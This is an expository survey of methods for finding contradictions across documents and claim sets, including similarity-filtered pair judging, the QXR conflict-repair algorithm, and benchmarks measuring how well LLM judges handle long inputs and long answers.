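The cheaper mode, Retrieve-Judge, starts by turning each section into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers. Passages with similar content get similar lists, and the program compares two lists a and b by their cosine similarity:

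similarity(a, b) = a·b / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. For each section, the program retrieves the 20 most similar ones, keeps those with a similarity above 0.75, and has a language model judge each remaining pair. This left 4,807 of the library's 193 million pairs, or about one in 40,000. Judging them cost $12.86 and took 4.8 minutes. At the same rate, judging every pair would cost about $516,000 and take 134 days.

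The second mode, Screen-Confirm, compares one chosen document with others without filtering by similarity. A model first rewrites the chosen document as a list of one-sentence requirements. A cheap model then reads the list together with one section of another document and flags every requirement that might be related to that section. A stronger model judges each flagged pair.

One call can therefore compare a section with hundreds of requirements, so screening calls increase with the number of sections instead of the number of pairs. Checking a document with 54 requirements against 885 sections took 885 screening calls and 216 confirmations, and cost $1.60. Baker and colleagues estimate that checking one such document against the whole library would cost $40 to $80 and take about an hour. Checking all 78 documents would cost thousands of dollars, probably much more than 78 times the estimate,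 because the average document has 614 requirements.

### How many conflicts each mode finds

Baker and colleagues tested both modes on 302 pairs of real passages, including 26 conflicts. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the pairs, a Claude Opus model challenged the labels, and people settled the disputes. The table shows recall both when the system is given the pair and when it must find the pair itself. "All related pairs" includes conflicts, redundancies and similar passages.

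| | Retrieve-Judge | Screen-Confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts, given the pair | 73% | 88% |
| Conflicts, must find the pair | 42% | 62% |
| All related pairs, given the pair | 65% | 80% |
| All related pairs, must find the pair | 46% | 47% |

Both modes lose much of their recall when they have to find the pairs. Retrieve-Judge's search brought up the other half of a conflict 57.1% of the time, and its judge recognised 73.1% of conflicts, which multiply to give the 42%. The search rate comes from only 14 conflicts. It was also measured without the 0.75 cut-off, so the $13 scan may find fewer than 42%.

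Screen-Confirm found 16 of the 26 conflicts, or 62%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 78%. The cheap model dropped six of the ten missed conflicts, and the stronger model mislabeled the other four. In an earlier version, the cheap model read about 6,000 requirements in one call. Cutting this to about 1,500 raised the number of conflicts found from 12 to 17, although the run cost 2.3 times as much. A later change that helped with redundancies reduced the number to 16. Even when a system reads every requirement, the model may not notice everything in its prompt.

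False alarms are common too. When given the pairs, Screen-Confirm labelled 57 as conflicts and was right about 23. Conflicts are probably much rarer in a real library than in the test. Baker and colleagues calculate that if they were ten times rarer, only about 6% of the reported conflicts would be real.

### What a similarity filter misses

One rule in the library forbids narcotics officers from wearing uniforms off duty, and another requires uniforms on extra-duty jobs. A narcotics officer who takes an extra-duty job can't obey both. But neither passage is among the 20 most similar to the other, so Retrieve-Judge never compares them.

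Searching by similarity can miss contradictions because it compares what passages are about overall, and a conflict may depend on one detail. The passages most similar to a rule tend to repeat it or discuss the same topic. Baker and colleagues tried retrieving more neighbours, searching by keywords, re-ranking the results and generating an imaginary partner passage to search with, but none of these improved recall usefully. The true loss of recall may be larger than they measured, because they built the test from passages that share at least some terms.

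*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found a similar gap between easy and realistic tests. In one test, its similarity filter lost only one of 211 conflicting passages. On real contradictions from Wikipedia, whose two sides were worded independently, only 84.2% of the pairs passed the filter. The judge recognised 67.4% of the contradictions, with a rate of 75.2% for explicit ones and 53.6% for those that required reasoning. Together, the filter and judge would catch 59.5% of the contradictions.

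The similarity cut-off also affects how many contradictions are found. *Privacy Washing* (2026) searched companies' privacy policies for contradictions and judged only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.5. Of the 32 contradictions it confirmed, 40.6% had a similarity between 0.50 and 0.55. With so many just above the cut-off, there are probably more just below it.

Retrieving a fixed number of neighbours avoids choosing a cut-off, but it doesn't solve the problem of dissimilar wording. *CLASH* (2026) retrieved 25 neighbours for each of 1,755 policy clauses, which left about 31,000 distinct pairs to compare instead of all 1.5 million. Retrieving more neighbours raised recall only slightly. Rewriting each clause as a sentence that included its context gave the best recall of four methods, so decontextualisation helps with finding contradictions as well as with web searches.

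Editing a document changes its embeddings and their nearest neighbours, so a conflict can also disappear from Retrieve-Judge's report when the document is scanned again, although nobody has fixed it. Baker and colleagues recommend Screen-Confirm for checking revisions because it goes through every section again. A generator that revises its own report after each check would face the same problem.

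A different score might find contradictions more directly. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) trains a model to describe each passage by a set of slots, so that two passages contradict each other if they give different values for the same slot. Standard search software can still apply the score to a whole collection. On a new test built from revisions of Wikipedia articles, MOLDCAST ranked contradictions above misleading alternatives three times as often as SparseCL, the leading earlier method.

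Banerjee and Usbeck's analysis found that the values act mainly as fingerprints of the numbers in a sentence. This would suit the two-hour and four-hour training rules. The Tarnbeck contradiction would be harder to detect, because 2011 on page 2 and "third year" in 2019 on page 25 are answers to different questions and conflict only after a subtraction.

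## QXR: testing whether a set of claims can all be true

Suppose a text says that Ann arrived before Bo, Bo arrived before Cy, and Cy arrived before Ann. Any two of these claims can be true together, so a verifier that compared every pair would find nothing wrong. But all three can't be true, because the first two imply that Ann arrived before Cy.

The Tarnbeck report could contain the same kind of conflict. Suppose page 2 says the company began in 2011, page 12 dates the Hull contract to 2019, and page 25 says the company was in its third year when it won the contract. Pages 2 and 25 can both be true if the contract came in 2013, and pages 12 and 25 can both be true if the company began in 2016 or 2017. A verifier can find the conflict only by considering all three pages together.

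A verifier could check every group of three claims, but 300 claims form nearly 4.5 million such groups, and some conflicts need more than three claims. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that no fixed group size is large enough to catch every conflict. The proof is similar to a case where ten guests stay in a hotel with nine rooms. A text claims, for each of the 45 pairs of guests, that the two slept in different rooms. Any 44 of these claims can be true together, because the two guests in the missing claim can share a room, but all 45 can't be true because there are only nine rooms.

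He and colleagues built QXR, a program that looks for conflicts of any size and removes claims until none remain.

### When every claim counts

In the hotel example, removing any one claim resolves the conflict. He and colleagues also construct a set where changing any one claim reverses the verdict on the whole set.

Imagine a night guard's log with one entry per hour. Each entry says either that somebody flipped the light switch or that nobody did. A final claim says that the light was in the same state at the end of the night as at the start. These claims can all be true only if the number of flips is even. In symbols, z(i) is the state of the light before hour i, with 0 for off and 1 for on, and x(i) is 1 if somebody flipped the switch in that hour:

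z(i+1) = z(i) ⊕ x(i), for i from 1 to N

z(N+1) = z(1)

The sign ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and 0 otherwise. The claims are consistent only if x(1) ⊕ x(2) ⊕ … ⊕ x(N) = 0. A log with three flips is inconsistent, but changing any entry gives two or four flips and makes it consistent. A verifier that skips one entry therefore can't determine whether the log is consistent.

The check itself is easy, since a short script could count the flips in one pass. A verifier fails here when it leaves something out, as sampling, similarity filters and short windows all do. He and colleagues cite research suggesting that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have trouble with functions of this kind, but they caution that this research doesn't establish a limit for language models used as judges.

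Few texts contain a chain like this, but financial accounts come close. If a report gives an opening balance, twelve monthly changes and a closing balance that add up correctly, changing any one figure makes the whole set inconsistent.

### Minimal conflicts and repairs

A *minimal unsatisfiable subset* is a group of claims that can't all be true, but could be if any one of them were removed. The three claims about Ann, Bo and Cy are one example, and the 45 hotel claims are another. The group can be large, because "minimal" means only that every claim in it is needed for the contradiction.

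A *hitting set* is a set of claims that includes at least one from every minimal unsatisfiable subset, so deleting those claims removes every conflict.

Rodler (2020), in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, gives an example in logical symbols that translates into five claims about a party:

- Bo came.
- If Bo came, Ann came.
- If Bo came, Cy came.
- Ann stayed away.
- Cy stayed away.

These claims contain two minimal conflicts. One consists of "Bo came", "If Bo came, Ann came" and "Ann stayed away", and the other is the same with Cy in place of Ann. "Bo came" belongs to both, so deleting it resolves both conflicts. Deleting "Ann stayed away" and "Cy stayed away" also works but removes two claims instead of one.

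*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that every minimal repair is a minimal hitting set of the conflicts, and that every minimal conflict is a minimal hitting set of the repairs.

The smallest repair isn't always the right one. If Bo did come to the party, deleting "Bo came" removes a true claim and leaves a set that is consistent but contains at least two false claims.

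### Conflicts that cross a split

Splitting a large set of claims in two and checking each half misses any conflict that depends on claims from both halves. For example, if the Ann-Bo and Bo-Cy claims are in one half and the Cy-Ann claim is in the other, each half is consistent even though the full set is not.

Such splits are common. If the claims in a conflict fall at random into two large halves, a two-claim conflict is split between the halves 50% of the time, a three-claim conflict 75% of the time, and a five-claim conflict 94% of the time.

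QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004, avoids this problem by searching one half of the claims while keeping the other half as background. It checks whether the background alone is consistent. If it is, at least one of the claims being searched must be part of the conflict, and if it isn't, the search can drop all of them at once.

Rodler notes that the background can also hold statements that the user trusts. If it held the official register's founding date, QuickXplain would look for the claims in the Tarnbeck report that conflict with that date, and would never list the date itself as a possible error.

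### QXR on eight claims

Suppose a program has extracted these claims from the Tarnbeck report:

1. Tarnbeck makes robots.
2. Tarnbeck began in 2011.
3. Its head office is in Leeds.
4. Its robots unload containers.
5. It supplies the port of Hull.
6. It had 40 employees when it won the Hull contract.
7. It won the Hull contract in 2019.
8. It was in its third year when it won the Hull contract.

Claims 2, 7 and 8 conflict. QXR starts by asking a judge whether the whole set is consistent. If the judge answers no, QXR runs QuickXplain. The table shows every question, assuming the judge is always right and the program stores the answers to avoid repeating questions.

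| | Claims shown to the judge | Consistent? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | No | The set contains a conflict |
| 2 | 5–8 | Yes | The conflict needs something from 1–4 |
| 3 | 3–8 | Yes | It needs claim 1 or 2 |
| 4 | 2–8 | No | It doesn't need 1, so it needs 2 |
| 5 | 2, 5–8 | No | It doesn't need 3 or 4 |
| 6 | 2 | Yes | It needs something from 5–8 |
| 7 | 2, 7, 8 | No | It doesn't need 5 or 6 |
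| 8 | 2, 8 | Yes | It needs 7 |
| 9 | 2, 7 | Yes | It needs 8 |

QXR then deletes the fewest claims needed to resolve the conflict, which here means any one of the three. The method doesn't identify which claim is wrong, so it may well delete the correct founding year. He and colleagues suggest setting a penalty for deleting each claim, so that the program would delete a magazine's date before an official register's, but they haven't tested this.

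Finally, QXR checks whether the remaining seven claims are consistent. If they are, it stops. Otherwise it finds the next conflict and repeats the process. It can also return the list of conflicts, which may be more useful than the repaired set to somebody checking a report, because they can then look up the date.

QXR can also divide the claims into overlapping groups, such as all the claims about one company, and look for one conflict in each inconsistent group before it deletes anything. In the experiments below, the whole set was a single group, so QXR dealt with one conflict at a time. This can lead to unnecessary deletions. In the party example, QXR might break the first conflict by deleting "Ann stayed away" and then have to delete another claim to break the second.

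### How many questions it takes

With a perfect judge, finding a conflict of k claims among N takes on the order of k × log N questions. In the example, 3 × log₂ 8 is 9, which happens to match the table, but the true number can be a few times larger or smaller because the bound leaves out a constant factor.

For eight claims, the method saves no questions over a simpler program that leaves out each claim in turn and checks whether the conflict disappears, which takes eight questions after the first. The method saves questions when the set is larger. For a three-claim conflict among 300 claims, k × log₂ N is about 25, while leaving out each claim in turn would take 300 questions.

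No method could do much better. There are 4,455,100 ways to choose three claims from 300. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities, so identifying the right three takes at least 23 questions in the worst case.

The bound assumes the judge never makes a mistake. If it were right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would answer all nine questions in the table correctly only 63% of the time. Some mistakes do little damage. If the judge wrongly called claims 2–8 consistent in question 4, QuickXplain would include claim 1 in the conflict, and QXR might delete it. The next check of the whole set would probably show that the real conflict remained. But if the judge gets the first question wrong, QXR stops immediately and leaves every conflict in place.

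The theory also assumes that adding claims can never remove a conflict. This is true in logic, but may not be true of a judge's answers. A judge might label claims 2, 7 and 8 inconsistent, but label the set consistent when it also includes the claim that Tarnbeck closed in 2013 and started again in 2017.

### How hard exact repair is

Finding the largest subset of the claims that can all be true is NP-hard. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. If anyone found a quick method for solving an NP-hard problem, every problem in NP would have one. Whether such methods exist is the P versus NP question, which is still open (Lance Fortnow, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, December 2026).

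Consistency repair is NP-hard because claims can encode 3-SAT, an NP-hard logic puzzle. In 3-SAT, every claim has a form like "Ann came, or Bo stayed away, or Cy came", and the task is to decide whether some guest list makes all the claims true. Such a list exists exactly when the best repair deletes nothing, so a program that always found the best repair would also solve 3-SAT. Choosing the fewest deletions is NP-hard even given a complete list of the conflicts.

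An NP-hard problem does not necessarily require exponential time. Until October 2026, researchers often argued that one did by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some fixed c above 0, every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps. Bill Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) describes the argument that if 3-SAT needs exponential time, so does any problem that 3-SAT can be translated into without growing much larger.

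OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time, apart from a much smaller factor, is:

2^O(n × log log n / √log n)

As n grows, log log n / √log n approaches zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every fixed c. An internal Claude model found another such algorithm, which appears in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed with a self-contained 18-page proof.

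Exact repair is still NP-hard, but the hypothesis is no longer evidence that it takes exponential time. The refutation doesn't show that a faster method exists for every such problem. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that results derived from the hypothesis may still be true. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up some other hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables. Gasarch suggests a weaker replacement, that for some c between 0 and 1 no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps.

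None of this makes checking a text faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method today's best solvers use.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and typical texts are probably much easier. If a report has ten separate conflicts of two claims each, there are only 1,024 ways to delete one claim from each, and a computer can quickly try them all. Finding the conflicts with a language model takes far more computation.

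### Direct prompting against QXR

He and colleagues tested QXR on sets of about 30 claims from two fact-checking datasets. Sets from VitaminC, which is based on revisions of Wikipedia articles, contained two to six contradictions, each between two claims. Sets from FEVER combined true claims with up to eight false ones and the evidence against them. One false claim could conflict with several pieces of evidence, so the conflicts overlapped more than in the VitaminC sets.

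Seven language models served as judges. In the direct method, the judge received the whole set of claims once and had to return the largest consistent group. In QXR, the same model answered each question with only "consistent" or "inconsistent".

Recall here is the share of the claims worth keeping that a method kept, and precision is the share of the kept claims that belonged in the repaired set. The table gives F1, which combines the two:

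| Judge | VitaminC, direct | VitaminC, QXR | FEVER, direct | FEVER, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.912 | 0.965 | 0.889 | 0.980 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.915 | 0.960 | 0.907 | 0.978 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.762 | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.962 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.611 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.964 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.837 | 0.981 | 0.897 | 0.983 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.954 | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.985 |
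| Mistral Large 2 | 0.739 | 0.972 | 0.865 | 0.976 |

QXR did better in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception was Opus 4.6 on FEVER, where direct prompting left little to improve.

The main weakness of direct prompting was over-pruning, or deleting more claims than necessary. An average VitaminC set has 28 claims and needs four deletions. Judging by its precision and recall, Sonnet 4.5 deleted about 13 when prompted directly. He et al. think the models notice that something is wrong but can't tell which claims are responsible. Four other ways of prompting, including worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, did not solve the problem.

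Deleting no claims would have scored about 0.92 on VitaminC and 0.94 on FEVER, calculated from the average sizes of the sets and repairs. Six of the seven judges scored below this baseline on VitaminC when prompted directly, while QXR beat it with every judge on both collections.

QXR sometimes keeps more claims than direct prompting but leaves more contradictions. With Sonnet 4.5 on VitaminC, it lost about one good claim per set, compared with nine for direct prompting. But it left roughly 0.6 of the four contradictions in an average set, while direct prompting left almost none. With this judge, direct prompting may be better for someone who wants every contradiction found.

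The answer format may also explain part of the gap. The direct method required the model to copy every claim it kept in full, so a claim it accidentally left out looked like a deletion. Asking for a list of claims to delete would have been a fairer test.

The largest gain looks especially doubtful. On VitaminC, Opus 4.6's recall rose from 0.574 with direct prompting to 0.968 with QXR. But its precision with direct prompting was only 0.654. Over-pruning can't explain this, because even deleting claims at random would leave precision at about 0.86. If a third of the model's answers were unusable and scored zero, the remaining answers could have had a recall of about 0.86. He et al. don't explain the low precision.

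QXR helped less on RAMDocs, a collection of search results that disagree with one another. With 30 extracts and ten conflicts per set, F1 rose for four of the five judges. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, went from 0.724 to 0.863. F1 for the fifth judge, Sonnet 4.5, fell from 0.882 to 0.870 because precision dropped more than recall rose.

None of these scores measures whether the remaining claims are true. The scoring accepts any smallest valid repair, so a method that deleted the true claim from every contradictory pair would lose no points.

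### From 30 claims to a long report

The experiments hardly test QXR's main advantage. Every planted conflict in VitaminC is between two claims, so a good judge could have found them all by checking the 378 pairs in an average set. He and colleagues did not compare QXR with pairwise checking, arguing that pairwise checks can't guarantee consistency and don't themselves produce a repaired set. It is still unknown how well QXR finds conflicts like the one between Ann, Bo and Cy in real text. The paper also doesn't report how many questions QXR used.

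The Tarnbeck report has ten times as many claims as a typical set in these tests. The number of questions per conflict grows slowly with the number of claims, but many of the questions include most of the claims. For a text ten times as long as the report, with ten times as many conflicts, k × log N would be about 14 times as large, because k rises tenfold and log N rises by about 40%. Each question would also be about ten times as long, so QXR would have to read about 140 times as much.

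A trained verifier might answer each question with less compute. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, trained a model that reads a whole set of statements and gives the set a single number, which is lower if the set is consistent. The model did better than prompted language models and methods that compare all pairs. The number doesn't show which statements conflict, but QuickXplain could find them by using it in place of the judge's answers, with a threshold to separate consistent sets from inconsistent ones.

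QXR also depends on the program that extracts the claims. If that program drops a qualifier, such as whether a figure for France's population includes the overseas departments, QXR may find a conflict that isn't in the report. QXR would also miss the real conflict in the report if the program dropped "in its third year".

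## Long-RewardBench and LongJudgeBench: how judges fare as texts grow

The judges in the QXR tests read about 30 short claims at a time. A judge that reads the whole Tarnbeck report has to handle 20,000 tokens, and good results on short prompts don't guarantee that it can.

A judge can meet a long text in two ways:

- **A long input.** A user supplies Tarnbeck's annual reports and asks when the company won the Hull contract. One model answers 2019 and another answers 2017. Both answers are short, but the judge has to find the right passage in a long document to choose between them.
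- **A long answer.** A user asks for a report on Tarnbeck, and two models write 30 pages each. The judge has to assess the pages themselves, including their organisation, completeness and consistency.

A judge may do well on one case and badly on the other, because the first may depend on a single passage, while the second can depend on every page.

### Long inputs: Long-RewardBench

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced Long-RewardBench, which tests judges on long inputs. Its 1,900 cases have inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and cover seven kinds of task, such as answering questions, summarising and citing sources. The judge picks the better of two answers in 1,000 cases and ranks two, three or four answers in the other 900.

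The researchers used automatic measures, such as word overlap with a reference answer, rather than human judgment to choose the better answers. They also produced many of the worse answers by damaging the input of the model that wrote them, for example by removing the document with the relevant facts.

In a first experiment, four judges compared pairs of answers, with 150 pairs at each input length. With inputs under 1,000 tokens, Skywork-Critic, a 70-billion-parameter judge, was right almost every time on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four judges fell below 50%, the score expected from guessing. On a synthetic reasoning task with 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0%.

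A score of 0% most likely means that the model gave no usable verdicts. Guessing can't produce a score that low, and Tang and colleagues found that judges given long inputs often ignored the required answer format.

The full set of pairs gives a less uniform picture. The table shows accuracy by input length, including two models before and after the training described below:

| | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
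|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 49% | 58% | 57% | 65% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61% | 57% | 60% | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 60% | 45% | 33% | 46% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 44% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B, before | 65% | 55% | 27% | 17% | 19% | 1% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B, after | 65% | 55% | 55% | 48% | 53% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 54% | 48% | 35% | 23% | 45% | 25% |
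| Qwen3-8B, after | 60% | 52% | 56% | 53% | 65% | 87% |

Not every judge collapsed past 4,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B did best on the longest inputs, probably because those pairs were easier to tell apart. Gemma-2-27B has a context window of about 8,000 tokens, which explains its zeros.

### What chance would score

Many of these results are meaningful only when compared with random guessing. A random choice between two answers is right 50% of the time. A random ranking is entirely correct 16.7% of the time for three answers (one in 6) and 4.2% for four (one in 24). Tang and colleagues use these figures and put chance accuracy for the whole benchmark at 37.5%.

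But the paper's appendix describes a more lenient way to score rankings, by the share of the N answers that are in the right position:

score = (answers in the right position) / N

A random ranking puts one answer in the right position on average, so chance would be 33.3% for three answers and 25% for four. Chance for the whole benchmark would then be about 43.4%. The best model after training scored 43.9%, which is clearly better than guessing by the first standard but about the same by the second.

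### Why the judges failed, and what training changed

Tang and colleagues blame the training of reward models, which rewards helpful and safe answers but seldom tests whether an answer agrees with a long document. They also measured attention and found that the models gave too little to the passages that mattered most for the verdict and too much to irrelevant text. Sometimes a judge's explanation contradicted its verdict.

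The researchers extended Con-J-Qwen2-7B's context window from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 in two standard ways. Both helped only somewhat on long inputs and made the model considerably worse on short ones.

Their own method has two stages. In the first, a strong model judges answers using only the relevant parts of a document. The researchers then put the irrelevant parts back and train a smaller model to reach the same verdict from the full text. In the second, several strong models score each answer separately and vote, and the smaller model learns to prefer explanations that match the majority verdict. Training took at most 36 hours on eight GPUs.

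Con-J-Qwen2-7B's overall score rose from 27.5% to 43.7%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 31.3% to 43.9%. Both ended above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40.9%, although that score is close to chance.

Most of the improvement on pairs came at lengths where the models had scored below chance. Con-J-Qwen2-7B gained almost nothing at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, but 73 points at 128,000. This suggests the training mainly taught it to give valid verdicts on long inputs. Even after training, it did little better than guessing between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens.

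### Newer judges on long inputs

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) tested newer judges on 243 pairs from Long-RewardBench. Two of the models below, Jev and d1-ultra, are "decision models", which answer multiple-choice questions with probabilities and don't write text.

| | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 84.7% | 84.7% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 82.7% |
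| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 71.8% |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 70.8% |
| d1-ultra | 76.3% | 66.1% | 39.6% | 19.5% | 45.9% |

GPT-5.6 stays far above chance at every length shown, so the collapse seen in 2025 no longer applies to the best judges. Each length has only 41 to 59 pairs, so a difference of ten points between two lengths could be luck. The judges also saw each pair in only one order.

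Scores on short texts predict these results poorly. On JudgeBench, where texts are much shorter, Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% and GPT-5.6 scored 93.1%, but on the long inputs Opus was 11 points behind GPT-5.6. The score for d1-ultra fell because its context window holds 32,000 tokens, so it rejected most of the longest inputs, and every rejection counted as a wrong answer.

### The full document against a truncated one

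*Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compares two small classifiers, one with a context window of 32,000 tokens and the other with a window of 8,000. Both take a document, a question and an answer, and mark each token of the answer as supported or unsupported by the document.

The test used 337 answers about stories, articles and government reports. The documents averaged about 17,500 tokens, and the researchers had added unsupported statements to half the answers.

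| | 32K window | 8K window |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with text cut off | 0% | 95% |
| Recall of unsupported text | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

On documents short enough to fit in both checkers' context windows, an existing 8K checker called LettuceDetect was slightly better than the 32K checker at telling which answers contained unsupported text, with an F1 of 79.2% against 77.0%.

The size of the gap is still puzzling. Liu and colleagues say that cutting a 15,000-token document to 8,000 removes roughly half the evidence, yet recall fell by almost 90%. A strict checker that can't find the evidence should also flag more text. One possible reason is that the answer comes last in the input, so cutting from the end would have removed it along with the evidence. The paper doesn't specify where the program cut the text. A cleaner test would run the same checker on full and shortened documents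 with the answer intact.

### A large window that a model barely uses

The same paper shows that a model can accept a long text without using most of it. The 32K checker started as a model with a shorter window. Researchers usually adapt such a model by hiding words in long documents and training it to fill them in. But nearby words are often enough to guess a hidden one, so this training does little to teach the model to use distant text. Afterward, the model could no longer reliably use evidence more than about 1,000 tokens away.

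Liu and colleagues changed which words they hid. They chose words in the second half of a document that also appeared in the first half, so the model had to look back to find them. They also added a penalty for changing the parts of the model that mattered most before:

total loss = prediction loss + (λ/2) × Σ F(i) × (θ(i) − θ*(i))²

Here θ*(i) is the original value of a parameter and θ(i) is its new value. F(i) measures how important the parameter was, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With both changes, the model could use evidence up to about 2,000 tokens away, but it still struggled at 4,000 or more.

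That is far less than its window of 32,000 tokens. It also makes the recall of 0.55 hard to explain, because much of the evidence in a 17,500-token document must be more than 4,000 tokens from the answer. Perhaps the later training for detecting errors let the model use more distant evidence, or perhaps the model learned to recognise the added statements by their wording.

The checker can read a whole text without running all 22 of its layers. Stopping after the 16th layer kept 97% of its F1 on validation data and used 73% of the computation. For a text of 24,000 tokens, this cut the time from 63 to 47 milliseconds. Stopping after the 11th layer halved the computation but kept only 85% of the F1.

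Large general models also use less context than their advertised windows allow. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 of them on 1,500 tasks with inputs of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. MiniMax-Text-01 has a window of 4 million tokens but scored only 45.0 out of 100, lower than many models with windows of 128,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only slightly with length, from 74.5 at 8,000 tokens to 71.8 at 256,000.

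Gemini's scores depended more on what a task required than on text length. The models tested scored 7 to 11 points lower on tasks that needed evidence from across the document than on tasks that needed only one part of it. Scores were especially low, below 49 on average, for finding contradictions and other errors and for keeping track of long dialogues. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

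### Long answers: LongJudgeBench

LongJudgeBench, which Chen, Dong and colleagues published in June 2026, tests judges on long answers. It combines six sets of texts, all with reference judgements made by people. The last column gives the average accuracy across all the judges and settings tested. The two figures for surveys are calculated from the published results.

| Texts | What people assessed | Accuracy |
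|---|---|---|
| Long chains of reasoning | Whether the final answer is right | 67% |
| Chinese research reports | Coverage, insight, readability, following instructions | 65% |
| Creative writing | Creativity, style, emotional effect | 58% |
| Scientific surveys | Structure; content | 56%; 54% |
| Medical reviews | Insight | 50% |
| Research reports with original layout | Logic, presentation, bias | 45% |

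Three experts scored each Chinese report. Two annotators scored each report with its original layout, and a third joined if they disagreed strongly. Pairs of experts ranked four surveys on each topic, and eight graduate students compared every pair of medical reviews. People don't fully agree on such questions either. For the Chinese reports, the original study reports 68% agreement among the experts, so an accuracy of 65% may be near the limit of what this test can measure.

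Each judge worked in four settings: without help, with a rubric (a list of criteria), with reference material such as a correct answer or an expert's report, and with both. The averages below leave out creative writing, which has no reference material.

| | No help | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 58.0% | 62.1% | 67.4% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8% | 58.0% | 66.5% | 64.3% |
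| GLM-5.1 | 61.2% | 62.1% | 65.0% | 60.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 59.4% | 62.3% | 61.2% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 53.5% | 55.2% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 47.4% | 49.0% | 54.8% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.0% | 52.5% | 47.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 41.7% | 47.4% | 55.5% |

Reference material raised accuracy on the chains of reasoning from 55% to 82%, which accounted for about three quarters of the average gain. That task is much easier with the correct answer at hand. Reference material helped little with the reports in their original layout.

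A judge's accuracy can fall below 50% even if it isn't guessing, because giving two reports the same score counts as wrong unless the experts also tied them. On the reports with their original layout, GPT-4o-mini was right only 35% of the time without help, but its scores had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the experts' scores, while guessing would give a correlation near zero.

Length alone doesn't explain the results either. Chen, Dong and colleagues divided each set of texts into four equal groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges. Accuracy generally fell with length for the reports with layout, the surveys and the reasoning. It showed no such decline for creative writing and no clear pattern for the medical reviews.

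### What judges miss in a long answer

Judges often fail to notice when a long answer doesn't address the question. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long and consisted mostly of general instructions for the software, with only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. Qwen3-Max also gave 8.85 to an answer about the wrong Anthropic technology, whose name was similar to that of the one in the question. People gave that answer 5.37.

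Omissions are hard to notice because they don't make any sentence wrong. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, the best LLM judges detected only 25% to 37% of planted omissions. Physicians who took a comparable test without the source document caught about a quarter to a third.

Some verdicts depend on which text comes first. When Chen, Dong and colleagues swapped the order of two pieces of creative writing, GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 79% of pairs and Kimi-K2.6 on 11%. GPT-5.2 did so on 56% of the medical reviews.

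Judges do much better when somebody breaks the assessment into narrow questions. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys and three models checked 341 specific requirements in answers to legal research questions. The study measured agreement with the attorneys' majority view by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e))

Here p(o) is how often two sets of verdicts match, and p(e) is how often they would match by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The models scored 0.71 to 0.73 and the attorneys 0.64.

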